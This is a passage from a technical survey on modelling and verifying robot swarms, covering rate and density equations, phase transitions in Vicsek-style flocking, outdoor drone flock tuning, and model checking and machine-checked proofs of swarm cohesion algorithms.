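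A swarm is harder to model when its members change their own settings. Liu and Winfield (2010), in *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems*, modelled robots that gain energy by bringing food home and use it when searching for food. An earlier version, Liu, Winfield and Sa's *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, gives the rules. A robot rests for less time after a successful trip and longer after a failure or a collision, and it also responds to its teammates' results. Over time the robots all end up with different resting times, which are hard to represent in a model that doesn't follow individuals. The model therefore keeps one average resting time for the swarm, gives a copy to each group of robots as it comes home to rest, adjusts the copy while they rest, and merges it back into the average when they leave.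 Liu and Winfield report that the model predicted the swarm's performance in simulation very accurately, and they then used the model to search for better settings.

Memory causes a similar problem, because a robot's next action depends on what it has seen. In *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Lerman, Jones and colleagues had robots choose between red and green tasks according to the mix they had recently observed. Their model replaces each robot's memory with a random one that has the right statistics, which gives a two-box equation like the one above. In the simplest version, the model has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions agreed closely with detailed simulations.

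This is decent evidence that the averaging works for simple robots in well-mixed arenas, but only the stick-pulling study compared a macroscopic model with a physical experiment in any detail, and that experiment had at most six robots. Agreement with a simulator supports the averaging but can't show that the simulator behaves like real robots.

### Swarms spread over space

All these models assume that robots and objects are spread evenly. Wandering tends to even out the robots, but not the objects. If all the pucks lie in one tenth of the arena, a robot there finds them at ten times the average rate and a robot elsewhere finds none.

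One remedy is to treat places as states, so that "searching in the north hall" gets its own box and its own equation. *Robust optimal density control of robotic swarms* (2022) contrasts this with models that treat space as continuous. These replace the counts with a density ρ, the expected share of the swarm per square metre at each point and time. A typical equation is

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv) + D∇²ρ

The first term on the right moves the density along with v, the velocity the controllers are designed to produce. The second spreads the density out, as random motion does, at a rate set by D. The boxes and the density are both mean-field models, in which a robot's behaviour depends on the average conditions around it rather than on its particular neighbours. Elamvazhuthi and Berman surveyed their use in swarm robotics in 2020, and newer applications include *Multi-Target Tracking via Mean Field Feedback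 Control* (2026).

*Navigating Robot Swarm Through a Virtual Tube with Flow-Adaptive Distribution Control* (2025) uses the equation without the random term to guide a swarm down an imaginary tube. In the model, no density flows through the tube's wall, but this keeps real robots inside only if they follow the designed velocity exactly. Wind or a slow motor could cause one to leave. The model also treats the positions of a finite swarm as independent samples from the density. Robots that avoid one another will usually be spread more evenly than independent samples, and robots that gather will be spread less evenly.

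*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* combines box models with density models by giving each behaviour its own density. Robots switch behaviours at rates that vary with place and time, while the total number of robots stays the same. To estimate the densities, the method replaces each robot's position with a small blur and adds up the blurs. The width of the blur matters for safety because a wide one can hide a crowd in a doorway.

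Clustering is harder to capture. Robots that collide slow each other down, others run into them, and a jam can grow even in a swarm that began evenly spread. A model that assumed even mixing would miss these jams, which can appear abruptly as density rises. *PDE-Constrained MPC of Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Robotic Swarms* (2026) models them for tiny bristle robots that keep moving forward while their heading drifts at random. It derives an equation for the swarm's density from the motion and collisions of individual robots.

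Researchers can also prove properties of density models. *Mean Field Behaviour of Collaborative Multi-Agent Foragers* (2021) set out to derive convergence guarantees for a swarm that leaves artificial scent trails. But the guarantees apply to the mean-field model, which is the limit for an infinitely large swarm, so using them for a swarm of 50 also requires showing how far that swarm can depart from the model.

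### Where the average misleads

In a small swarm, chance can stop the work even when the equation predicts that it will continue. Suppose nine robots share ten sticks, and each robot that grips a stick holds it until another comes to help. The stick-pulling equation predicts that 18% of the robots will always be searching, so work continues indefinitely. But eventually all nine robots will happen to be holding separate sticks, leaving none to help, and work will stop for good. If the same encounter rates apply to individual robots, at the original density of sticks, this takes about three minutes on average. With 90 robots and 100 sticks it takes about a day, because that many robots are much less likely to all be holding sticks at once. The equation gives 18% in both cases because it contains only the ratio of robots to sticks. Ijspeert and colleagues found that with very long gripping times,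 work stops whenever there are fewer robots than sticks. In the equation, this happens only below 0.74 robots per stick.

A large swarm is not safe from chance either if its members' behaviour is correlated. If every pair of robots has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number searching becomes

√(N × ⅓ × ⅔ × [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

A correlation of ρ = 0.05 is too weak to notice by watching two robots, but in a swarm of 600 it raises the standard deviation from 11.5 to 64. At this correlation, the standard deviation never falls below about 10% of the swarm's size, however many robots the user adds. Robots may be correlated because they copy one another or share the same conditions, and a common-cause failure is an extreme case. Lerman and colleagues think large correlated fluctuations are unlikely when robots are fairly independent and act on local information. This is reasonable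 for laboratory experiments with pucks, but less so for outdoor drones that fly in the same wind and rely on the same satellite signals.

Averages can also describe an outcome that never happens. Suppose a swarm has to choose between two equally good sites, A and B, and each robot repeatedly picks three others at random and adopts the majority's choice. If x is the share choosing A, the rate equation is

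dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The equation predicts that any majority grows until it is unanimous and that an exact tie persists. Over many runs that start from a tie, the average is half the robots at each site, but in practically every run the whole swarm ends up at one site. The equation gives the two stable outcomes correctly but is less reliable about which one will occur. If A starts with 51% of the robots, the equation predicts that A will always win, but with 100 robots B would win more than 40% of runs. With 10,000 robots, B would win fewer than 10%.

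*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) first analyses two voting methods with equations for an infinite swarm. It then checks the results with a master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible set of counts. The number of robots determines the amount of randomness in this equation, so the modeller doesn't have to guess it. The paper also checks the results with simulations and robot experiments, started from random mixtures of states.

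Rare events matter most for assurance, because many safety requirements forbid something from ever happening. Suppose 100 cloakroom robots each stand still 5% of the time, independently of one another, and the limit is breached when 10% or more are still at once. The chance of a breach at any moment is 2.8%, or about 40 minutes in every 24 hours. With 1,000 robots, the chance is less than one in a billion. But if the stillness of any two of those 1,000 robots had a correlation of 0.05, the limit would be only about one standard deviation above the average, and breaches would be common. Lerman and colleagues caution that their methods give little insight into worst cases and extreme values unless outcomes fall within a narrow range. To check a limit like this, an engineer needs a model that includes chance and correlation, such as a master equation or many simulated runs of individual robots.

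## Finding the settings at which behaviour changes abruptly

When the members of a swarm copy one another, the correlation between them can depend sharply on the settings, although the calculations with correlated robots treated it as a fixed number. A little more sensor noise or space between members may turn a group that moves together into scattered individuals. An abrupt change like this at a critical value of a setting is called a phase transition. A rate equation that works on one side of the transition may fail on the other, so an assurer has to find the critical value.

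### The Vicsek model

The standard example is a model with a single rule, which Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues introduced in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995). N particles move over a square of side L, all at the same constant speed v. A particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. At each time step, every particle:

1. takes the average heading of all particles within distance 1, including itself;
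2. adds a random error, equally likely to be anything from −η/2 to η/2;
3. moves a distance v in the resulting direction.

The measure of order is the length of the particles' mean velocity divided by their speed:

φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (Nv)

The length of the average heading vector is 1 when all particles head the same way, 0.71 when half head north and half head east, and near 0 when a large number head in random directions. Random headings don't cancel exactly in a small group. Ginelli (2015) explains in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* that the remainder is about 1/√N for N particles, so ten drones with no coordination score about 0.3.

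When the noise η is high, the particles wander independently. When it falls below a critical value, they start to move in a common direction, although they have no leader and the rule favours no direction. Vicsek and colleagues estimated the critical noise for a very large swarm at 2.9 radians, at a density of 0.4 particles per unit area. The particles can therefore move together even when each one may miss the average heading by up to 83 degrees and, if they are evenly spread, has little more than one other particle in range. Raising the density at constant noise also produces common motion.

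The particles have no size and never avoid one another, so these values don't carry over to real machines. Density can even have the opposite effect. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) reports that small flocks stayed fairly well aligned, but headings diverged as robots and obstacles filled the arena, because the robots kept steering to avoid collisions. A tester who varies density should look for an upper boundary as well as a lower one.

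### A gradual change or a jump

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the change is continuous. Just below the critical noise η_c, order grows from zero in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45 as noise falls. The growth is still steep, since the formula gives more than a third as much order at 1% below the critical noise as at 10% below it.

Grégoire and Chaté (2004), in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, simulated larger swarms and found that the change was abrupt. Close to the critical noise level, a swarm was usually either ordered or disordered and seldom in between. They argued that the change had looked smooth only because the earlier swarms were too small.

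Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007), in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, worked out how large a swarm has to be for the jump to become visible. At a density of 2 and a speed of 0.5, the square has to be about 128 units wide, which means about 33,000 particles. With about 8,000 particles the curve looked smooth, and with 131,000 the order suddenly switched between high and low. The 1995 simulations had at most 10,000 particles.

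The size of the space matters because order and density reinforce each other. Particles in a crowded patch align well, and a patch that moves together collects stray particles. In a large enough space, dense, ordered bands form and travel through a sparse, disordered background. Bands have a typical width, so a smaller space has no room for one. Chaté and colleagues found that bands appear at about the same size of space as the jump does.

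Others argued that the kind of transition depends on more than size. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* used simplified networks to argue that it depends on how noise enters. Particles in the original model perceive their neighbours perfectly but make errors when steering, while those in a common variant make errors when perceiving their neighbours. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), a review of the dispute, reported that the original model still changed smoothly with 131,044 slow-moving particles. Vicsek's later review, *Collective motion* (2010), also identifies speed and the type of noise as key factors.

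Chaté and colleagues replied that the networks do not represent moving swarms, and that slower particles need a larger space before the jump appears. The second argument could be used to explain away any smooth result as the product of too small a simulation, and they could not run simulations large enough to test speeds below about 0.05. But they found a jump in every case they could test. *Finite-size scaling as a way to probe near-criticality in natural swarms* (2014) accepts that very large swarms change abruptly, and adds that a wide range of smaller ones behave as if the change were continuous.

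The jump matters even to engineers who will never fly 33,000 interacting drones, because it can occur in much smaller systems. Grégoire and Chaté saw a sharp drop with only 2,048 particles when they used errors in perception, which seem at least as realistic for a drone with poor sensors. *Role of Random Interaction Connection in the Order Transition of Active Matter* (2025) reports a jump in a system of about the original size, found by varying how readily particles perceive one another. However, Guisandez, Baglietto and Rozenfeld, in *Heterogeneity promotes first to second order phase transition on flocking systems* (2017), turned the jump into a gradual change by giving particles sufficiently different noise levels. Real machines differ from one another, so a simulation with identical members may show a jump that the real swarm doesn't have.

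Tests on a small swarm can miss both an abrupt change in behaviour and a way the swarm can fail. Grégoire and Chaté added attraction between particles to hold the group together, then slowly strengthened the alignment. A group of 4,096 particles made a smooth transition to collective motion and stayed whole, but a group of 16,384 broke into pieces joined by thin filaments before it moved off together.

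The boundary may also move as the swarm grows. In one of the models in *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024), larger swarms became ordered only at lower noise, so a large swarm could lose its order at a noise level that a small test swarm tolerates. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), which simulates robots modelled on young locusts, larger swarms took longer to align and ended up less ordered.

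### Chaos and parameter sensitivity

Two runs of the same swarm can also diverge because of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If an error of 1 centimetre in a drone's position doubles every 2 seconds, it passes 10 metres after 20 seconds. Measuring the position ten times more accurately delays this by less than 7 seconds. Nobody can forecast that drone's path for long, but the flock's shape, speed and spread may be almost the same in every run. Random noise can also separate paths. Chaté and colleagues found that neighbouring particles in ordered Vicsek swarms drift apart sideways while the swarm keeps its common motion.

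With parameter sensitivity, a small change in a setting alters how the group as a whole behaves. Knowing the starting positions more accurately doesn't help, so the designer has to move the setting away from the value at which behaviour changes abruptly or control it more tightly. A tester can distinguish parameter sensitivity from chaos by repeating runs from different starting positions and then changing the setting by a few per cent. Chaos changes the paths in the first test but may not change the group's order or spread, whereas parameter sensitivity changes the order or spread in the second.

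Near an abrupt change in behaviour, the starting state can determine what the whole group does. When Chaté and colleagues slowly raised the noise and then lowered it again, the swarm lost its order at a higher noise level than the level at which it regained order. Between those levels, a swarm tended to stay in whichever state it was already in. If a gust scattered a flock like this, the flock could stay scattered after the wind dropped.

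### Thirty drones outdoors

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, dealt with parameter sensitivity on real machines. Their earlier flock of ten drones had oscillated, and its control method didn't work above 4 metres per second. They spent four years redesigning it. They explain that flocking rules that are stable in idealised simulations tend to oscillate and break down when the flock's members have delays, uncertain measurements and limited acceleration.

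A simple equation shows what delay does. Suppose a drone corrects an error x in its spacing at a rate k, but its information is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

When the controller's gain k multiplied by the delay τ is below about 0.37, the error fades smoothly. Between about 0.37 and 1.57, the error swings back and forth as it fades, and above 1.57 the swings grow. With a delay of one second, a controller with k = 1.5 settles, but one with k = 1.6 does not. Noise keeps setting off new swings. Higher speeds make the problem worse because a neighbour flying at 8 metres per second has moved 8 metres since it sent a one-second-old message, and braking distance grows with the square of speed.

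The redesigned rule limits the velocity difference between two drones to about what they could eliminate by braking over the distance r between them, which is roughly √(2ar) for a braking rate a. Close neighbours therefore have to match velocities almost exactly, while distant ones can differ more. Drones also repel one another at short range, and virtual walls keep them in the arena.

The model has 11 parameters, too many to tune by hand. An evolutionary algorithm tested 100 combinations of values in each of 150 generations, using the better ones to generate the next set. Each test was a simulated ten-minute flight of 100 drones with noise and a one-second delay. Each flight received six scores from 0 to 1, for avoiding collisions, avoiding walls, flying in the same direction, keeping up speed, staying in large groups and leaving no drone isolated. The algorithm multiplied the six scores,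 so good scores on the others could not offset a very bad one.

The best flight scored 0.92 at 4 metres per second and 0.80 at 8. When the team simulated each winning combination of settings another 100 times, the average scores fell to 0.81 and 0.73, and drones occasionally collided. The best settings were also risky because the algorithm favoured dense flocks, which align well but leave little room for error. Before flying real drones, the team strengthened the repulsion and alignment and accepted a sparser, more sluggish flock.

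Thirty drones flew outdoors at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, all at the same altitude, in square arenas 200 to 260 metres wide. The team measured how well the drones' velocities matched, their average speed and the distances between them. In the 10-to-15-minute flights that the paper presents, there were no collisions or critical oscillations, with or without virtual obstacles. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was between 12 and 30 metres. The smallest distance was between about 5 and 15 metres, but satellite positioning was off by 2 or 3 metres, so the closest drones may have been closer than measured.

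This is good evidence for those drones at those speeds. The team also mapped part of the boundary in simulation. At 32 metres per second, safe flocking needed a delay below one second and a radio range above 240 metres. But they acknowledge that they did not analyse stability rigorously, and they give a separate working range for each parameter. Separate ranges can mislead when parameters interact. In the delay equation, k = 1.5 is stable with a delay of 1 second, and k = 0.75 with a delay of 2 seconds, but k = 1.5 with a delay of 2 seconds is far outside the stable region.

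### Mapping the boundary and keeping a margin

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) mapped a boundary in simulation and then looked for it outdoors with ten drones. Each drone reacted to the two neighbours that influenced it most. The alignment gain controlled how strongly it matched their headings, and another setting controlled how strongly they attracted it. With low alignment the drones stayed close together but flew in different directions, and with high alignment they flew together in the same direction. The order fluctuated most in a critical region between the two. A ground station relayed the positions and commands, so the trial didn't test radio links between drones.

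In simulation, the critical region ran from an alignment gain of 0.05 to 0.075, but outdoors it ran from 0.1 to 0.2. A designer who trusted the simulation might have chosen 0.1, where the simulated order had levelled off, and put the real flock at the lower edge of its critical region. The researchers think the main reason for the difference was their simplified model of how a drone responds to commands. In simulation, the boundary also shifted with flock size and the presence of an intruder. When an intruder flew at the flock, order levelled off only at about 0.3, and a flock of 20 needed roughly twice the alignment gain of a flock of ten.

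A tester could combine these lessons in a procedure like this:

1. Choose several measures, such as order, the size of the largest connected group and the smallest separation. A perfectly aligned flock may still have split in two.
2. Vary each setting in simulation, along with conditions that the designer doesn't control, such as delay, wind and lost messages. Go both up and down, to find any range where the result depends on the starting state.
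3. Vary the most important settings together and map where the behaviour changes. Trying ten values of each of 11 parameters would take 100 billion combinations, so most of the map has to come from random samples, with more of them near the boundary.
4. Repeat this for several swarm sizes, including the intended one, with enough runs at each point.
5. Operate real machines at a few settings on both sides of the boundary, to measure how far the simulated one is out.
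6. Choose a setting far enough from the boundary to cover that error, the worst expected disturbance and any drift in use.

The fourth step can be inconclusive even with thousands of members. *Generalized particle systems* (2026) simulated a flocking rule with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 members and found that the peak in the fluctuations grew from 2.3 to 10.4 to 29.3, as expected near a phase transition. But it couldn't determine whether the change was gradual or abrupt, because it had only two runs at each setting and the largest swarm hadn't fully settled when they ended.

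Conditions can also push a swarm towards a boundary while it is operating, so an operator needs some warning. Possible signs are larger fluctuations in the order and slower recovery from disturbances, which can occur because the tendency to return to the usual state often weakens near a transition. Vicsek and colleagues saw both large fluctuations and slow convergence near the critical noise. But in Verdoucq and colleagues' simulations, flocks in the critical region recovered from the intruder faster than well-aligned flocks did. Small disturbances might have given a different result, but quick recovery doesn't prove that a swarm is safely far from a transition. Fluctuations can also give little warning, because they may peak in a very narrow range of noise, as they did where Chaté and colleagues saw a sharp jump.

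Verdoucq and colleagues suggest deliberately flying near the transition rather than keeping a wide margin from it, because a flock there responds strongly to a threat, though they acknowledge that it also responds more to measurement errors and wind. A flock could instead fly well aligned and lower its alignment gain only when it needs to be flexible. This would probably be slow, because in the outdoor trials an aligned flock took about 15 seconds to loosen, while a loose one aligned in about 5 seconds.

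## Proving properties of a swarm algorithm

Repeated simulation can show roughly where a swarm's behaviour changes, but it covers only the runs that are simulated. Model checking, the exhaustive check used in property-driven design, covers every run of a mathematical model with a finite number of states. It either confirms that a logical formula always holds or produces a counterexample, a run that violates the formula.

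### The alpha algorithm on a grid

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied model checking to the alpha algorithm in 2012. Real robots can be in infinitely many positions, so they had to simplify the swarm before giving it to NuSMV, an open-source model checker:

- Robots move on a square grid, one square at a time, facing north, south, east or west. No two share a square, and a robot steps aside if the square ahead is occupied.
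- The grid wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the top re-enters at the bottom.
- A robot can hear any other robot in the eight squares around it. With α = 1, it is connected if it hears at least one.
- Robots otherwise follow the alpha rule, except that the random turn is always 90 degrees to the left or right.

The property to check, for each robot i, was

□◇conᵢ

Here conᵢ means that robot i is connected, ◇ means "at some later moment" and □ means "always". A robot may lose contact with the others, but it must always reconnect later. This is slightly weaker than either of Winfield and colleagues' statements of cohesion, because the robots don't all have to be connected at the same moment.

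Dixon and colleagues also had to decide how the robots' steps fit together in time. They tried four versions, with two robots on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 and three robots on 5×5 and 6×6 grids. The verdict was the same on every grid:

| Timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any robot may take many steps before another moves, but none waits forever | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
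| Each robot moves once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All robots move at once | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues had expected the first version to be the most realistic, since real robots share no clock. But it lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another waits. In its counterexample, one robot takes several steps while the other stands still, and they end up driving in different directions forever. When robots take turns, one that has lost contact may have to wait before it can react. The researchers chose simultaneous movement because the real robots have nearly equal speeds and check their connections several times per step, so two robots that lose each other turn back at almost the same time.

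The three-robot counterexample for simultaneous movement is more informative. Two robots drive north, one behind the other, while a third starts beside them and drives south. After one step the third has lost contact. It reverses and returns to its starting square, but by then the others are two squares further north. They don't turn back, because they are still in contact with each other. All three then drive north at the same speed forever, with the third just out of range.

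Doubling the radio range to two squares did not prevent failures with three robots, and neither did raising α to 2. With α at 2, all three robots drove the same way in some runs, each looking for a second neighbour. Julien Nembrini, who had studied the alpha algorithm in simulation and on real robots, had already described the underlying flaw, which is that if a single link joins a robot or group to the rest of the swarm, that link can break without any other robot reacting.

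Dixon and colleagues then copied the settings and starting positions from their counterexamples into the NetLogo simulator, and each time saw a run fail in the same way. The simulator could also handle larger swarms, some of which still split up. Running the model checker first mattered because it supplied starting positions to try, whereas a tester simulating from random starting positions might miss such a failure.

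They also proved that some failures carry over to larger grids. If the robots in a failing run would gain and lose contact at the same moments on an infinite grid, the run also fails on every larger wrap-around grid. Successes do not carry over this way, so the result for two robots covers only the grids that Dixon and colleagues checked.

### Why the number of states explodes

Three robots is a very small swarm, and the reason for stopping there is arithmetic. A robot on an n × n grid has n² positions, four directions and two modes, so r robots have (8n²)ʳ combinations:

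| Robots | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 69 billion |
| 10 | 10²³ | 10²⁷ |

With simultaneous movement, NuSMV took less than a second for two robots and more than an hour for three on a 6×6 grid. If the time grows in proportion to the number of states, a computer 200 times faster would allow just one more robot on the 5×5 grid.

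Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, used symmetry to reduce the number of states. If every robot shifts two squares east, or the whole swarm rotates by 90 degrees, nothing that matters to the algorithm changes. They therefore fixed one robot's position and direction and described the others relative to it. For three robots on an 8×8 grid, this cut the number of states from 134 million to 1.1 million. Checking time on a 6×6 grid fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The largest grid they could check with three robots grew from 8×8 to 16×16.

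The full check, which had a limit of five days, still could not be completed with a fourth robot. This is unsurprising, since symmetry divided the number of states on the 8×8 grid by about 128, but each extra robot multiplies it by 512. Antuña and colleagues found a counterexample with four robots after restricting the starting positions. Disproving a property can be feasible even when proving it is not, because a single run that violates the property is enough to refute it.

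A counting abstraction exploits another symmetry: identical robots are interchangeable. It records how many robots are in each state, as the macroscopic models do, but keeps whole numbers instead of averages. This greatly reduces the number of combinations when each robot has only a few possible states, as in the cloakroom swarm. For ten alpha robots on a 5×5 grid, it reduces 10²³ combinations only to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, because each robot has 200 possible states and few robots are ever in the same one. Counting therefore works best for requirements about what robots are doing, such as standing still, and less well for requirements about where they are.

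### Calculating probabilities for a foraging swarm

The alpha algorithm fails verification if even one run among billions violates the requirement, but many requirements tolerate occasional failures. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each possible change of state and calculates how likely the swarm is to meet the requirement.

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of finding food in each step and gives up after ten steps. Let pₖ be its chance of success with k steps left. Then

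pₖ = 0.1 + 0.9pₖ₋₁, with p₀ = 0

which gives p₁₀ = 65%. A probabilistic model checker solves equations like this for all the states of the swarm. The answer is exact for the model, apart from rounding, so it can include rare events that would take a huge number of simulated runs to observe.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012) used the tool PRISM to apply this to Liu and Winfield's foraging swarm, in which robots gain energy from food and use it to search. Dixon's *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* describes the model, in which each robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, heading home or resting. A typical property was that a swarm of more than n robots would have an average energy above E within a given time. The researchers varied the chance of finding food and made it depend on how many robots were foraging. When they used the settings from an earlier study of the same swarm,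 they got similar results.

The counting abstraction can handle large numbers of robots, but only by leaving out their locations. It also leaves out collision avoidance, although Dixon notes that an extra state could represent it. The model's probabilities can account for competition for food, but the model cannot show that robots form a jam at the entrance to the nest.

*Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, by Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, models small drones, including their locations, as they search for a person in a disaster area. Each drone flies outwards through a branching grid and chooses branches according to virtual scent left by the others. Drones that stop along the way form a communication link back to the base. The model's results for the chance of reaching the person within 30 minutes closely matched those of existing simulations. Gainer and colleagues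 could calculate the expected time to contact exhaustively only for up to seven drones. For larger swarms they used 4,000 random samples, so those results have a sampling error. They also assumed that no drone would crash or get lost, which makes the expected times optimistic for planning a rescue.

### A verdict for any number of robots

A result for three robots may not hold for thirty, and neither symmetry nor counting solves this. A user may not know the swarm's size in advance, and robots can break down during a mission. Parameterised model checking aims to determine whether a property holds for every swarm size. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning no program can solve it for every system, but it can be solved for some.

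Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, keep one robot in full detail and replace all the others with the set of states that at least one of them is in. The set does not record how many robots are in each state, so it is the same for two robots driving north and one driving south as for 200 driving north and 100 driving south. When a robot leaves a state, the model includes both the case where other robots remain in that state and the case where the robot was the last one there and the state drops out of the set.

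This abstract model includes every run of a swarm of any size, so a property that holds in the model holds for swarms of every size. But the model may also include runs that no actual swarm could produce, so a failure might be spurious. If the check fails, the next step is to look for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which extra robots don't change whether the property holds. At that size, an ordinary model can reproduce everything in the abstract one that matters to the property. The engineer then only has to check sizes up to the cutoff. Some systems don't have a cutoff, so the search may never end.

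For the alpha algorithm on a 5×5 grid, the search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of three. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds and showed that the property fails, which means that it fails for every swarm of more than two. By comparison, directly checking five robots took 197 seconds, and the attempt with seven timed out. (The paper gives α as 2, but then two robots could never be connected and the property would fail for them as well. It reports that the property holds for two, which fits α = 1.)

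"Fails" here means that at least one bad run exists, though that run may be very unlikely. In the counterexample, all the robots start in one square, then one drives in one direction and the rest drive in the opposite direction. If each robot picks one of four directions at random, this happens 19% of the time with three robots but only about once in 26,000 starts with ten. Larger swarms can fail in other ways too, so these figures don't give the overall risk. A user deciding whether to deploy ten robots needs to know that risk as well as whether the algorithm can fail.

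The method also suits some properties better than others. It relies on all swarms above the cutoff behaving alike, whatever the property, while many emergent behaviours appear only once a swarm is large enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, therefore look for an emergence threshold, a size at and above which a particular property always holds. Their procedure has four steps:

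1. Build an abstract model similar to the earlier one.
2. List its possible runs, cutting off repeated cycles once further repeats can't affect the formula.
3. Count how many robots it would take to produce each run. From the largest of these counts upwards, adding robots can't change the verdict on this property.
4. Check a swarm of that size. If the property holds, it holds for every larger swarm as well, and the size is an emergence threshold. If it fails, it fails for every larger swarm.

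In principle, this procedure always ends with an answer, because it deals with one property at a time. Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate it with a simplified version of the beta algorithm, Nembrini's improvement on alpha. When a beta robot loses a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one. If the number is below a threshold β, the robot turns back. This rule is meant to catch the broken links that alpha robots ignore.

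The property was that every robot knows it will eventually become permanently connected to all the others, directly or through a chain of robots. On a 5×5 grid with β = 0, the calculation gave a size of 16. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that a model checker would find the property fails at that size, so no swarm of 16 or more is certain to settle into a stable cluster.

This is weaker evidence against the beta algorithm than it seems. With β = 0, the turning-back rule as they describe it would never apply, because a number of neighbours can't be below zero. They may have meant "no more than β". They also left implementing the procedure to future work. Their other tool couldn't handle seven robots, and exhaustively checking 16 would be far harder, although finding one bad run might be easier. Both of their case studies gave negative results, so neither demonstrates a useful property that appears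 above some swarm size and then persists.

Their assumptions also limit what "any size" means. All robots are identical and move in synchronised steps on a finite grid that wraps round. The alpha model has no collision avoidance and lets robots share squares. A swarm of 1,000 on a 5×5 grid would average 40 robots per square, so the result covers swarms that could not physically exist, but not 1,000 robots spread over a field.

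### Continuous motion and machine-checked proofs

Other methods avoid the grid by using hybrid automata, which combine discrete modes, such as "waiting", with quantities that change continuously, such as a position or a clock. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) uses them to model robots that synchronise their flashing lights. Each robot has a clock that rises from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets it to 0, and every other robot multiplies its own clock by, say, 1.3. If another robot's clock was at 0.8, it would pass 1, so that robot also resets its clock to 0 and the two are synchronised.

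Schupp and colleagues' software calculates a region that contains every state the robots can reach. The region may also include states they can't reach, but proving that all of it leads to synchronisation proves that the model synchronises. They proved synchronisation for up to 280 robots when each clock had an exact starting value. That amounts to little more than one simulated run, because the starting values determine everything that follows. When they let each starting value vary by just a hundredth of the cycle, they could prove synchronisation for two robots but not for three within a minute. The robots in this example don't move, so the work has yet to show that the method can handle a moving swarm.

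A proof assistant can handle continuous space and any number of robots, but people have to write the proof, and the software checks every step. Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, used the proof assistant Coq to design drones that form a radio relay between a base and a moving rescue team. The rescue team's own drone has the lowest number, and the base launches relays in ascending order. Each relay follows a lower-numbered drone.

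Part of the argument shows that a drone that moves stays within radio range of its target. Let R be the radio range and D the furthest any drone can move in one round. A drone that moves always ends up within R − D of where its target was at the start of the round. The target can move at most D in the same round, so the two end up at most (R − D) + D = R apart.

Avoiding collisions is harder because a drone that gets too close to one with a lower number must withdraw, for example by changing altitude, which could strand the drone behind it. Balabonski and colleagues therefore gave each drone a warning light to switch on when it might have to withdraw, so that others can choose a different target. They also required R to be more than 7D. The proof takes about 10,500 lines.

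Zhou and Hunt's view that pure swarms give up formal verifiability therefore seems too strong. These drones coordinate by local sensing, and the proof covers any number of them. However, the proof assumes that all drones act in synchronised rounds, every drone reaches its intended position exactly, none is faulty and the base never runs out of relays. The collision guarantee is also weak, since it rules out only two launched drones being at exactly the same point at the end of a round. Real drones have width and can also collide while moving between positions.

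### What a proof about a model is worth

The main objection to all this work is that its proofs apply to models rather than to deployed swarms. The alpha results support this objection. Dixon and colleagues' result for two robots depends on the relative timing of the robots' steps. Antuña and colleagues rejected simultaneous movement, which Dixon and colleagues thought most realistic, because it would let two robots swap squares by passing through each other. They also built their own model of the algorithm, in which the property holds for two robots taking turns in a fixed order on a 5×5 grid, whereas it fails in the earlier model. They believe their model is closer to what the algorithm was intended to do, but say more work is needed to find out whether either model is wrong.

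A property may also hold in the model because of the model's simplifications. Antuña and colleagues found that the property holds for three robots on 2×2 and 3×3 grids. If the radio range is one square, this result is trivial, because every square on a wrap-around grid that small is within range of every other. On a 4×4 grid, a lost robot driving away from the swarm may meet it again from the other side, so Dixon and colleagues used only larger grids.

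The best reply treats failures and successes differently. An engineer can test a counterexample in a simulator or on real robots. If the failure occurs there, the model has been useful even if it is crude, and if it doesn't, the engineer has learned what the model gets wrong. The details of a counterexample may still be artificial. For example, the lost alpha robot trails the others forever only because all three have exactly the same speed, and a slightly faster robot would catch up. But a slightly slower one would fall further behind, and Nembrini's earlier finding suggests that the weakness is real.

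A proof of success needs more support, because it applies to the robots only if the model includes everything they can do that affects the property. A grid with four directions cannot represent a robot that turns by 30 degrees. A model that deliberately allows more behaviour than the robots are capable of, such as Schupp and colleagues' regions, is safer, but it can still omit a slipping wheel or a lost message. Dixon accepts that verification is not meant to replace simulation or experiments with real robots.

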